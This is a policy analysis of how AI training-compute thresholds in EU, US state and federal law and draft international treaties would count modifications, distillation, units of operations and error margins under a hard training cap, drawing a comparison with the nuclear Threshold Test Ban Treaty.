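MIRI's definition of a training run may not cover merging, because averaging two sets of weights arguably doesn't optimise anything. Even if merging counts as a training run, it uses far too little compute to reach any of the draft's thresholds. A developer could therefore merge two unrelated models, each trained with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP, into one with a combined 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, without carrying out a prohibited run.

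### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

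The Commission made the threshold relative because retraining a large model takes more compute than retraining a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones.

A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead:

- If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier becomes the provider above about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25.
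- For any other general-purpose model, it becomes the provider above about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23.

A modifier that becomes the provider has duties that mainly cover its own changes, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

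This is a reasonable way to assign paperwork. The original provider has already documented most of the model, and making every small firm document it again would achieve little. The Commission observes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

The one-third threshold fails to limit training in the example. A third of 6 × 10^23 is 2 × 10^23, so the first modifier, at 1.9 × 10^23, stays below the threshold. If the "original model" for each later modifier is the version it received, the threshold rises to about 2.6 × 10^23 for the second modifier and 3.3 × 10^23 for the third. Each firm can use more compute than the one before because the Commission measures its modification against a total that includes the earlier work. If each modifier stayed just under a third, the model's total compute would pass 10^24 at the second step and reach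 almost 18 times that of the base model after ten.

The merging rule would put the final model's total at 1.17 × 10^24, but this doesn't change the result, because only a provider has to calculate a total and none of the three firms is presumed to be a provider.

If the first modifier could not find out or estimate the base model's compute, its threshold would drop from 2 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^22, and the same modification would make it a provider. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure. The lower threshold is based on the assumption that the base model was small, which makes the one-third rule stricter. But a cap that adds the base model's compute to the modification's would need to assume a large base model, because a small figure would leave more room for further training.

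The one-third threshold may also be too high to capture some significant changes. On the rounded figures above, turning V3 into R1 took about a fifth of V3's compute, and R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming. An unconnected firm that did the same work would have fallen below the Commission's threshold. The Commission could still treat that firm as a provider, because the fraction is only indicative, but a firm planning a modification would have little basis for predicting whether it would.

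### Whose training run counts in California and New York?

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model". That is clear enough when one company does everything. When a second company modifies a first company's model, the sentence supports at least three totals. Applied to the third modifier in the example, they are:

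- 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, if only the modifier's own work counts
- 7.9 × 10^23, if the original run also counts, whoever carried it out
- 1.17 × 10^24, if the preceding model brings its whole history with it.

The middle reading fits the words best, but it oddly counts the base model and the last modification and leaves out the two modifications in between.

New York's law has the same ambiguity because the current version, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, repeats California's sentence. Its definition of "frontier developer" makes the ambiguity matter less for disclosure and more for a cap. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated firm adds 2 × 10^25. On the broadest reading, the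 result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26. But neither firm has used 10^26 itself, so the model probably has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

The statutory wording doesn't settle whose earlier training counts toward a new model's total. Legislators could accept that gap because a model above 10^26 operations currently usually comes from one company that did nearly all the training. A treaty that copied the wording would let each government choose which earlier training to include in the total.

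California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with the problem more directly. Its main threshold was 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a model above that threshold would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less fine-tuning, it would have counted as a "derivative" of the original.

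SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was easier to apply than the EU's fraction, because a modifier needed to know only its own compute and whether the original model was covered. For an original trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are close, at 30% and one third of the original's compute. For an original trained with 10^27, SB 1047's threshold would have been only 3%. Like the EU rule, SB 1047 judged each modification separately. Scaled down to a 10^24 cap, its limit would be 3 × 10^23 operations per fine-tune, and all three steps in the example would pass.

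### A slip in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act bill follows the same pattern, with one change of wording. It counts compute from the original run and from any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The official summary omits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill names both, so a developer would find it hard to argue that light fine-tuning falls outside the count.

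The last item causes trouble because the bill separately defines "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. Under this definition, publishing weights counts toward the training total even though it takes almost no computation. Further pre-training on new data may take a great deal of computation, but it arguably does not count unless it qualifies as fine-tuning.

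The definition is also circular. A substantial modification is a change to a frontier model, but the drafters use the term to determine whether a model is a frontier model. The term may therefore have no effect when the base model is below the threshold.

The faulty definition likely comes from a clash of terms. New York's text uses "material modifications" when it counts compute, and "substantially modified" when it decides whether a released model needs a new report. The FRONTIER Act reserves "material modification" for changes to a company's safety framework, so its drafters probably used "substantial" instead and adopted the wrong definition with it. The bill orders the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but those criteria must stay within the faulty definition, so Congress would have to correct the text.

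The mistake could spread, since *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the Act would displace. Treaty drafters can avoid the mistake by using one term for changes to a model's weights and another for changes in how people can use the model.

### Post-training and older models in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues caps the training run instead of the model. Article II defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, and Article IV prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Every step in the example uses 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the draft would stop the chain at the first modifier, a stricter result than any domestic rule gives.

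This is stricter than the main cap requires. After the first modification the total would be 7.9 × 10^23, and a developer could legally use the same amount in a single pre-training run, with approval. According to the commentary, the lower limit is meant for models created before the agreement, but the article applies it to every model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also restates the limit without restricting it to those older models.

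Smaller steps produce the opposite problem, because the draft has no rule for adding runs together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs just under 10^23, but runs below 10^22 need no approval. Adding 41 runs of 0.99 × 10^22 each would bring the 6 × 10^23 base past 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could finish them in about ten months. An inspector who discovered the sequence could argue that it was one long run, but the definition is unclear on this.

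If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same numerical limits as the MIRI draft but relies even more heavily on inspectors paying attention. It treats 30 days of silence from its international agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time, so a modification could go ahead without anyone having checked the model's history. The MIRI draft's requirement for written approval is safer.

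Both texts also classify as post-training any training of a model created before entry into force. This is one of their most useful provisions, because without it a developer could keep training an old model for years and claim that the treaty covered only new ones.

A training cap could not copy the EU's treatment of older models. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that extension across each model's whole lifecycle. It also excuses providers from retraining old models, or making them unlearn data, where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. A two-year delay is tolerable for paperwork, but under a prohibition it would allow two more years of training on the models already closest to the limit.

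### Counting by lineage

The table shows what each approach would do with the example. The American figures apply each law's way of counting to a 10^24 cap.

| Approach | Compute considered at the third modification | Outcome under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | 1.9 × 10^23 | No modifier presumed responsible |
| EU rule on reused weights | 1.17 × 10^24 | Third modification illegal |
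| California and New York, own work only | 1.9 × 10^23 | All legal |
| California and New York, original run plus own work | 7.9 × 10^23 | All legal |
| SB 1047, scaled to the cap | 1.9 × 10^23 | All legal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 1.9 × 10^23 | First modification illegal |

A treaty should start from the EU rule on reused weights but separate it from the question of who counts as a provider. A model's total would then include every distinct training run that contributed to its weights, whoever carried it out. In the example, the three modifications would raise the total from 6 × 10^23 to 7.9, 9.8 and 11.7 × 10^23. The first two would be legal, but the third would exceed the cap, so the third firm would have to stop after adding 0.2 × 10^23.

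A cap should count compute across a model's whole lineage because it is meant to keep models above a certain level of training from existing, and the final model's abilities don't depend on how many companies shared the work. If the count restarted with each new firm, the simplest way around the treaty would be to set up more firms. Lineage counting does penalise small modifiers for other people's computing. The third firm wants to do exactly what the first did, at the same cost, but only the first may do it. That would be a good reason to reject lineage counting for a reporting duty, which has a different purpose.

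The firms modifying the model in the example are also not small. To use 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP on a 40-billion-parameter model, a firm has to train it on almost 800 billion tokens, which costs around $190,000 at MIRI's price per operation. A hospital or university adapting the same model might use 100 million tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. More than 800 such adaptations, each built on the last, would fit within the compute left for the third firm. Adaptations made separately from the same model don't add up, since each resulting model inherits compute only from its own ancestors.

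The objection is stronger when a base model is already at the limit, because then even a tiny adaptation is illegal. Exempting very small modifications would solve this, provided the exemption is small enough. An exemption at 10^22 FLOP would allow the 41-step chain described above. With an exemption at 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $100 at the same price, getting from 6 × 10^23 to 10^24 would take 4,000 consecutive modifications. The hospital's adaptation would use well under 10^20 FLOP.

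Modifiers would also need to know how much compute they had inherited. The simplest arrangement is for every developer to publish a running total with its weights, or to file it with the treaty's technical body if the figure is confidential. If there is no total, the modifier could estimate one from the model's size and training data. If that is impossible too, the treaty should presume that the model is already at the cap and allow only exempt modifications. Nobody can verify all of this on small unmonitored clusters, so at that scale the rule would depend partly on honest records.

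Models that were above 10^24 FLOP before the treaty need a separate allowance, because counting inherited compute would otherwise ban every non-exempt change to them. MIRI's figure of 10^23 FLOP would work if it applied to the total of all later training along a line of descent instead of to each run. For gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, this would allow 2% more training compute in total.

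### Distillation

Lineage counting adds an older model's training compute to a new model's total only when the new model inherits its weights. It therefore misses distillation, in which a student model with its own weights gains ability by learning from a teacher's outputs. Suppose an unpublished teacher took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Generating answers with it takes another 0.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a student on those answers takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Lineage counting would leave the teacher's 5 × 10^24 FLOP out of the student's total.

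The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. They must still count the compute used to generate private data, so the student's cumulative total is 2.5 × 10^23. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training, and the exclusion fits poorly with the lifecycle rule. If a provider distils its own large model into a smaller one, the smaller one is arguably a further development of the same model and would therefore fall under the same duties. But the annex leaves the larger model's training out of the smaller one's total, and it is unclear which rule prevails.

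The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule took the opposite approach. Above its 10% threshold, exporters had to include the teacher's training operations in the student's total if the teacher was unpublished. That total would be about 5.25 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the EU figure.

New York briefly tried something between the two. New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The student inherited the teacher's legal status without any addition of compute. But the clause was narrow:

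- The teacher had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, so a model distilled from another distilled model escaped.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher, with similar or equivalent capabilities.
- The technique had to be supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge was probably outside it.
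- The cost covered only the final training run.

The March 2026 amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole original article and replaces it with one that omits the distillation clause. None of its ten legislative findings explains the omission. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), the governor complained in general terms that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity".

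New York may have dropped the distillation clause simply because it copied another law. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) cites sources who said the governor's replacement text was nearly verbatim SB 53, which has no such clause. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* (Lapowsky) reports that legislators had included the clause to reach companies like DeepSeek, and quotes an anonymous source who said the change "let China off the hook". That overstates what the clause could do, because the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company with a single $6 million distilled model would have had no duties. New York's reversal is therefore weak evidence that a distillation rule is unworkable.

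The $5 million figure would be far too high for a cap in any case. At MIRI's compute price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. The student model in the example would cost around $200,000 to train.

The MIRI draft has no formula for counting the teacher model's compute in distillation, so the student's run would count as 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That run would need approval, and inspectors would see the training data and check the code against the list of permitted techniques. They could keep distillation off that list, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

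Adding the teacher's full compute to the student's, as the Diffusion Rule did, would be too blunt for a treaty. A student that learned a little from a large model would inherit as much as one that copied it closely, and web text now contains the outputs of so many models that developers could not trace every teacher. A better rule would cover only deliberate distillation from a model above the cap and treat it as post-training of that model. The student's training and the generation of its data would then count against the teacher's 10^23 allowance. In the example, they use 2.5 × 10^23 in total, so the project would be illegal.

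New York's repealed definition is a usable starting point for that rule, once drafters remove its requirements that the student model be smaller and that the learning be supervised. A developer could still distil from a model just under the cap, then use the student to teach another, with up to 10^24 FLOP of new training each time. Neither lineage counting nor the post-training allowance would stop this, so whoever approves each run would have to consider where its training data came from.

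## In what unit is compute counted, and how much error is allowed?

Once a treaty has settled which training counts toward a model, developers still have to calculate how much compute that training used. They usually estimate the number of operations rather than count them, using either the chips they ran or the size of the model and its training data. The two estimates seldom agree exactly. The result also depends on what counts as a single operation, because chips can work with numbers of different lengths.

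These differences are tolerable under a disclosure law, because a developer that is unsure of its total can file the report anyway. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same differences could determine whether a training run is legal.

### Estimating from the hardware

The European Commission lets providers use any method of estimation, and its guidelines describe two common ones. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

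*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they ran, and *H* is their peak theoretical speed in FLOP per second. *U* is utilisation, the average percentage of the chips' capacity that the developer used. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

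One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, the value of *N* × *L*. Multiplying this by the peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, although the figure in the guidelines is 6.5 × 10^23.

Utilisation is the weakest part of this calculation. At 35%, the same chip-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23. A developer can measure utilisation from its own logs, but the guidelines don't define it precisely. Nvidia's standard monitoring software uses "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. That share can be close to 100% while the chip performs less than half the arithmetic it could. A developer that entered 95% for the Commission's example would get 1.25 × 10^24, which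 is above the cap. A treaty should define utilisation as the operations performed divided by the operations possible at peak speed.

### Estimating from the architecture

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large language models, the Commission accepts the six-operations rule of thumb as a shortcut:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the total number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

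The Commission offers this formula only for "some dense" models, meaning models that use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are sparse and use only a fraction. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. If *P* is the total number of parameters, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the earlier figure of 3.3 × 10^24 and above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The longer method gives the right answer because it counts the operations performed in each pass. A treaty that adopted the formula would need to define *P* as the number of parameters used per token.

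Developers can also miscount *D*, because they sometimes train on the same data repeatedly. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission correctly uses the product, about 10 trillion tokens. A developer that entered only the 61 billion distinct tokens would understate its compute by a factor of 164.

The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with passage length. For a standard design, this work raises the operation count by a fraction roughly equal to the passage length divided by 12 times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). A model 8,000 numbers wide needs about 8% more operations for passages of 8,000 tokens, and 133% more for passages of 128,000. Developers usually use very long passages only in a short late stage of training,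 so the effect on the whole run is smaller.

The Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, but its test is almost certainly a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with passages of a billion tokens. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite applies the one-twelfth test to the model's width, so the drafters probably confused width with the number of parameters. The error does little harm in guidance that allows any reasonable method, but in a treaty annex, a government could rely on the literal wording to defend an undercount.

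### What counts as one operation

A number's precision is its length in bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

In the EU, the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The California and New York laws use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which leaves open whether precision affects the count, although the plainest reading is that each operation counts once. The MIRI draft agreement counts either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit (FP16) operations, whichever is higher.

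The table applies these rules to two runs under a 10^24 cap, on the assumption that an operation's weight is proportional to its number of bits. One 32-bit operation therefore counts as two 16-bit operations, and one 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit operation. US export controls weight chip speeds in a similar way.

| Counting rule | 32-bit run of 6 × 10^23 operations | 8-bit run of 1.2 × 10^24 operations |
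|---|---|---|
| EU, and the plainest reading of US state laws | 6 × 10^23: legal | 1.2 × 10^24: illegal |
| 16-bit equivalent only | 1.2 × 10^24: illegal | 6 × 10^23: legal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 1.2 × 10^24: illegal | 1.2 × 10^24: illegal |

Counting only 16-bit equivalents would be a poor choice for a cap. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, so an 8-bit operation is evidently about as useful in training as a 16-bit one. A developer could double the number of operations it was allowed by switching from 16 bits to 8, or quadruple it by switching to 4. Both the EU and MIRI rules prevent this.

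If every operation counts equally regardless of precision, a developer using shorter numbers reaches a threshold sooner. The 16 H100s in the calculation by Scher and colleagues would need about two weeks instead of one to reach 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic.

MIRI's rule is stricter than the EU's only at high precision. The difference would rarely matter for large language models, which developers seldom train mainly in 32-bit arithmetic. The stricter rule could help against a developer that packed several short calculations into one long operation to reduce its count. But MIRI's definition doesn't specify how to convert between formats. If negotiators converted by chip time instead of by bits, the 32-bit run in the table could come to about 9 × 10^24, because an H100 performs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic roughly 15 times more slowly than its fastest 16-bit arithmetic.

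Mixed formats cause a similar problem. Chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the results in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. If each addition counted as two 16-bit operations, the total for an ordinary 16-bit run would rise by half. A treaty that used MIRI's rule could avoid this by basing the count only on the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

Unlike the European phrase, the American one covers integers, which is a clear advantage. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act measures compute in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on precision doesn't mention integer arithmetic. Developers often run finished models on 8-bit or 4-bit integers to save time. If the older model that generated the synthetic data in the earlier example ran entirely on integers, the developer could argue that none of the generation was floating-point work, which would reduce the total from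 1.17 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^23.

The Act's definition of a floating-point operation is too broad in another respect. It includes any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading even copying a number would count. Neither of the Commission's formulas includes copying.

A treaty also has to specify whether a multiplication and an addition that a chip performs in a single instruction count as one operation or two. The factor of six in the Commission's shortcut follows the usual convention of counting them as two. The state laws don't address this, so a developer could try to halve its total by counting each pair as one.

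The simplest unit for a treaty would combine the EU and American approaches by counting every arithmetic operation once, whether integer or floating-point and whatever its precision, with multiplications and additions counted separately. Negotiators could then cover packed calculations with a specific rule and wouldn't need a conversion table for every number format.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training is complete. The provider must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. When it notifies the Commission that a model has reached or will reach the 10^25 threshold, it gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25.

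This is sensible for a reporting system. A provider slightly below the threshold can notify the Commission to be safe, and a more exact figure would add work without much changing how the Commission supervises the model.

Under a cap, the same margin would leave a wide band in which nobody could tell whether a run was legal. If a developer declares 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24. To be sure of staying below 10^24, it has to declare no more than about 7.69 × 10^23 (10^24 divided by 1.3). On the narrower count, the developer in the synthetic data example is at 7.7 × 10^23, so the margin uses up all of the allowance it seemed to have left, which was almost a quarter of the total.

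The margin also lets developers report different figures for the same amount of compute. Two firms that each used 10^24 FLOP could declare 7.7 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24, and the true amount would be within 30% of each reported figure. Since the Commission lets the provider choose the estimation method, a firm near a cap would have a reason to choose the method that gives the lower figure.

Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. A total of 1.04 × 10^24 becomes 1.0 × 10^24 at two significant figures, which is no longer above the cap. The guidelines don't specify which way to round, and the Commission's examples are inconsistent, with 1.56 rounded down to 1.5 in one and 1.296 rounded up to 1.3 in another. Under a cap, developers should report more digits or always round up.

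The California and New York laws contain no error margin. They don't settle how confident a developer must be that a model is below 10^26 operations, so each developer has to decide for itself.

An overshoot of 30% would probably make little difference to safety, because it is equivalent to about three months of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The margin matters mainly because a government accused of allowing an illegal run could reply that the total was within the permitted error, which is the kind of dispute a numerical limit is supposed to prevent. The errors that sparse models can produce are more serious, because a factor of 18 could hide a whole generation of progress or indicate one that had not happened.

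### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, whose 150-kiloton limit took effect on 31 March 1976. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House release, reproduces the full treaty text, which contains no margin of error. But weapons designers couldn't predict a test's yield exactly, so a test planned to stay within the limit might exceed it.

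The two governments dealt with this in a separate understanding. According to the wording published by the Federation of American Scientists, they accepted that technical uncertainties "may result in slight, unintended breaches" of the limit, and agreed that one or two a year would not count as a violation. The provision became known as the "whoops" clause (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

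A 1976 memorandum by President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, describes the American position in more detail. A slight breach would still be cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States would review each breach to check that it wasn't part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Scowcroft told the American negotiator not to commit to any particular size of permissible breach, which avoided creating a second, higher limit but left "slight" undefined.

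The tolerance affected how close to the limit the United States was willing to test. The same memorandum confirmed that the country would test at design yields up to the full 150 kilotons, though Scowcroft also asked for measures to make higher yields less likely. A tolerance clause in a compute treaty could similarly lead developers to plan runs of exactly 10^24 FLOP and rely on the clause to excuse any excess.

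The understanding was also oral at first, which caused confusion within the US government. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Fred Iklé, then head of the US arms control agency, complained that he had only recently learned what the American negotiator had agreed to in October 1974. A compute treaty should put any tolerance in writing from the start.

Uncertainty about small breaches lasted for years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight violations, and concluded that this uncertainty justified negotiating stricter verification. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban had misrepresented the uncertainty to delay further limits. If they are right, opponents of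 an agreement can make political use of even a harmless margin of error.

The case for tolerating breaches is weaker for training than for nuclear tests. The designers of a nuclear device learn its yield only after it explodes, but a large training run takes days or months, so the developer can keep a running total of compute and stop before the limit. Developers also save copies of a model at regular intervals, so a developer that found it had exceeded the cap could delete the later copies and return to the last one below the cap.

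### Buffers, fixed methods and tolerance

Negotiators could deal with error by requiring a buffer below the cap. The fairest version would require the top of a developer's error range, rather than its central estimate, to stay below 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 30% uncertainty could then plan for about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 5% uncertainty could plan for 9.5 × 10^23. Developers would lose some of their allowance, but they could recover most of it by measuring more carefully. A fixed buffer for everyone would be simpler to administer, but it would give developers no reason to improve their measurements.

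A fixed method would reduce the need for a large buffer. An annex could define an operation, list each chip type's peak speed in each number format, and specify how to measure utilisation. It could also require developers to calculate the total from both chip-hours and token counts, and to explain any large difference. For example, if a run crashes and has to repeat a day's work, the chip-hours will include the lost day, but a count of the tokens in the planned training data will not. A method that consistently overestimated compute by 10% would still be workable, because it would lower the effective cap equally for everyone.

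The test ban treaty is a useful model for checking such a method. Its original protocol required each side to share the yields of two past or future tests from every geologically distinct testing area. Each yield had to be as close as possible to the limit, and at least a tenth of it. This data would show how strongly an explosion of known size registered on seismic instruments in that type of rock. Without such a correction, estimates could be far off. Van der Vink and Paine report that when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, a formula based on tests in Nevada gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

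States could calibrate compute counts by running the same small training job, with a known number of operations, on each main type of chip and comparing the results. They should do this before the cap takes effect. The nuclear data exchange was tied to ratification, and the two sides did not complete it until June 1988, more than twelve years after the 150-kiloton limit began to apply.

A tolerance clause would still be useful for genuine mistakes, such as a faulty log that a developer discovers after training. It should cover only unintended excesses up to a set size, such as 2%. It should also require the developer to report the excess promptly and delete every copy of the model saved after the run passed the cap. Developers might treat 1.02 × 10^24 as the real limit, but that would do much less harm than an argument over what "slight" means.

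An allowance of one or two breaches a year would be harder to copy. The United States carried out about 220 nuclear tests in the 14 years before ratification, roughly 16 a year, so officials could consider each doubtful case individually. Competing companies in a single country might carry out many more training runs near a cap. One careless developer could use up a national allowance for all the others, so a limit on the size of each excess would be fairer than a yearly quota.

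## How does a presumption that can be rebutted differ from a hard cap?

Even if every state counted compute the same way and nobody disputed a model's total, EU law and a training cap would treat that total differently. A cap would forbid a run above the limit, while the EU's presumption only determines who has the burden of proof. Below 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission in practice has to establish that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, while above it the provider has to show that the model doesn't.

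A right of rebuttal can correct some of the mistakes that come from using compute to measure capability. Whether it would work in a treaty depends on who would judge the evidence and what the developer could do while waiting for a decision.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission if its model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will pass it. The provider may include arguments with the notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics (European Commission, *Article 52* page, current to July 2026).

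The European Commission's guidelines allow a provider to make two kinds of argument. It can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Or it can accept that the model has them and argue that the model still presents no systemic risk. The guidelines explain in some detail how to make the first argument, but give little idea of what would make the second succeed.

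A provider arguing about capabilities supplies the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) or, before training is finished, a forecast of them. The Commission strongly advises including information on anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its size, its training data and the tools it will use. The provider bears the burden of evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the total compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 10^26 FLOP has a harder case to make than one at 1.1 × 10^25.

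A provider can't support its case by showing that its model refuses dangerous requests or that its security would prevent theft of the weights. In the European Commission's view, such safety measures manage a risk that still exists. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that a provider may contest the classification if the model would present no systemic risk even without them. This test is sensible because a thief or a later modifier could remove the safeguards.

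The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider see a draft of the decision and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. An acceptance can be reversed, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was substantially incomplete or misleading.

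Article 52 establishes the right to contest the presumption and places the burden of proof on the provider, since it requires the Commission to reject arguments that fail to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. The exclusion of safety measures and the rule that duties continue during the review come from guidance rather than the legal text.

Most of these rules could work in a treaty, but the standard of comparison could not. The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 may now be far behind it, even though it is no less capable than it was. A moving standard makes sense for a regulator deciding where to direct its attention. Under a cap, however, every exemption could raise the frontier and make it easier for the next developer to show that its own model was behind.

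A treaty would need a fixed standard of danger, which the EU doesn't offer. The European Commission (2025) released supporting studies that include a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, but the AI Act leaves the official methods to later legislation. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category. That flexibility would be dangerous in a prohibition because each government could interpret the category to suit its own developers.

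### Designation from below

The EU can also correct the opposite error, in which a capable model falls below the threshold. The Commission may designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert. Annex XIII of the Act lists the designation criteria, and the Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

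DeepSeek-V3 shows why this route exists. Its pre-training used only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities, the extra duties begin once the Commission informs the provider. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but didn't. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

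A cap would benefit from a similar designation power, because better algorithms will make models below 10^24 FLOP more capable. But designation usually comes too late to prevent the training, and it would be unfair to punish a developer for a run that was legal at the time. A treaty could still forbid further training of a designated model, or its transfer to others. The MIRI draft agreement includes a power to pause an approved run that shows worrying behaviour. This is better timed, because it can stop a dangerous model before it is finished.

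### The 10^23 criterion

The 10^23 FLOP figure in the Commission guidelines is weaker than the presumption. It is an "indicative criterion" of whether a model is general-purpose, and evidence about a model can show that it is general-purpose despite falling below the figure, or that it is not despite exceeding it.

One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to turn speech into text. It generates text and used ten times the indicative 10^23 FLOP, so it meets the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. But if it can only transcribe speech competently, it isn't general-purpose, and the rules for general-purpose models don't apply. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose because it can perform a wide range of tasks well.

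The guidelines also describe no notification or decision for this criterion, so the transcription model's developer makes the first assessment itself, and the Commission can challenge it later. This saves work for a regulator that might otherwise have to examine hundreds of harmless models.

A cap could not use the criterion in this form. A developer that wanted to spend 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a transcription model would conclude that the cap didn't apply. Other states might learn of the run only afterwards, and would then have to prove that the model could do more than transcribe. The example is still useful to treaty drafters because it identifies a kind of model that a cap would forbid for no good reason.

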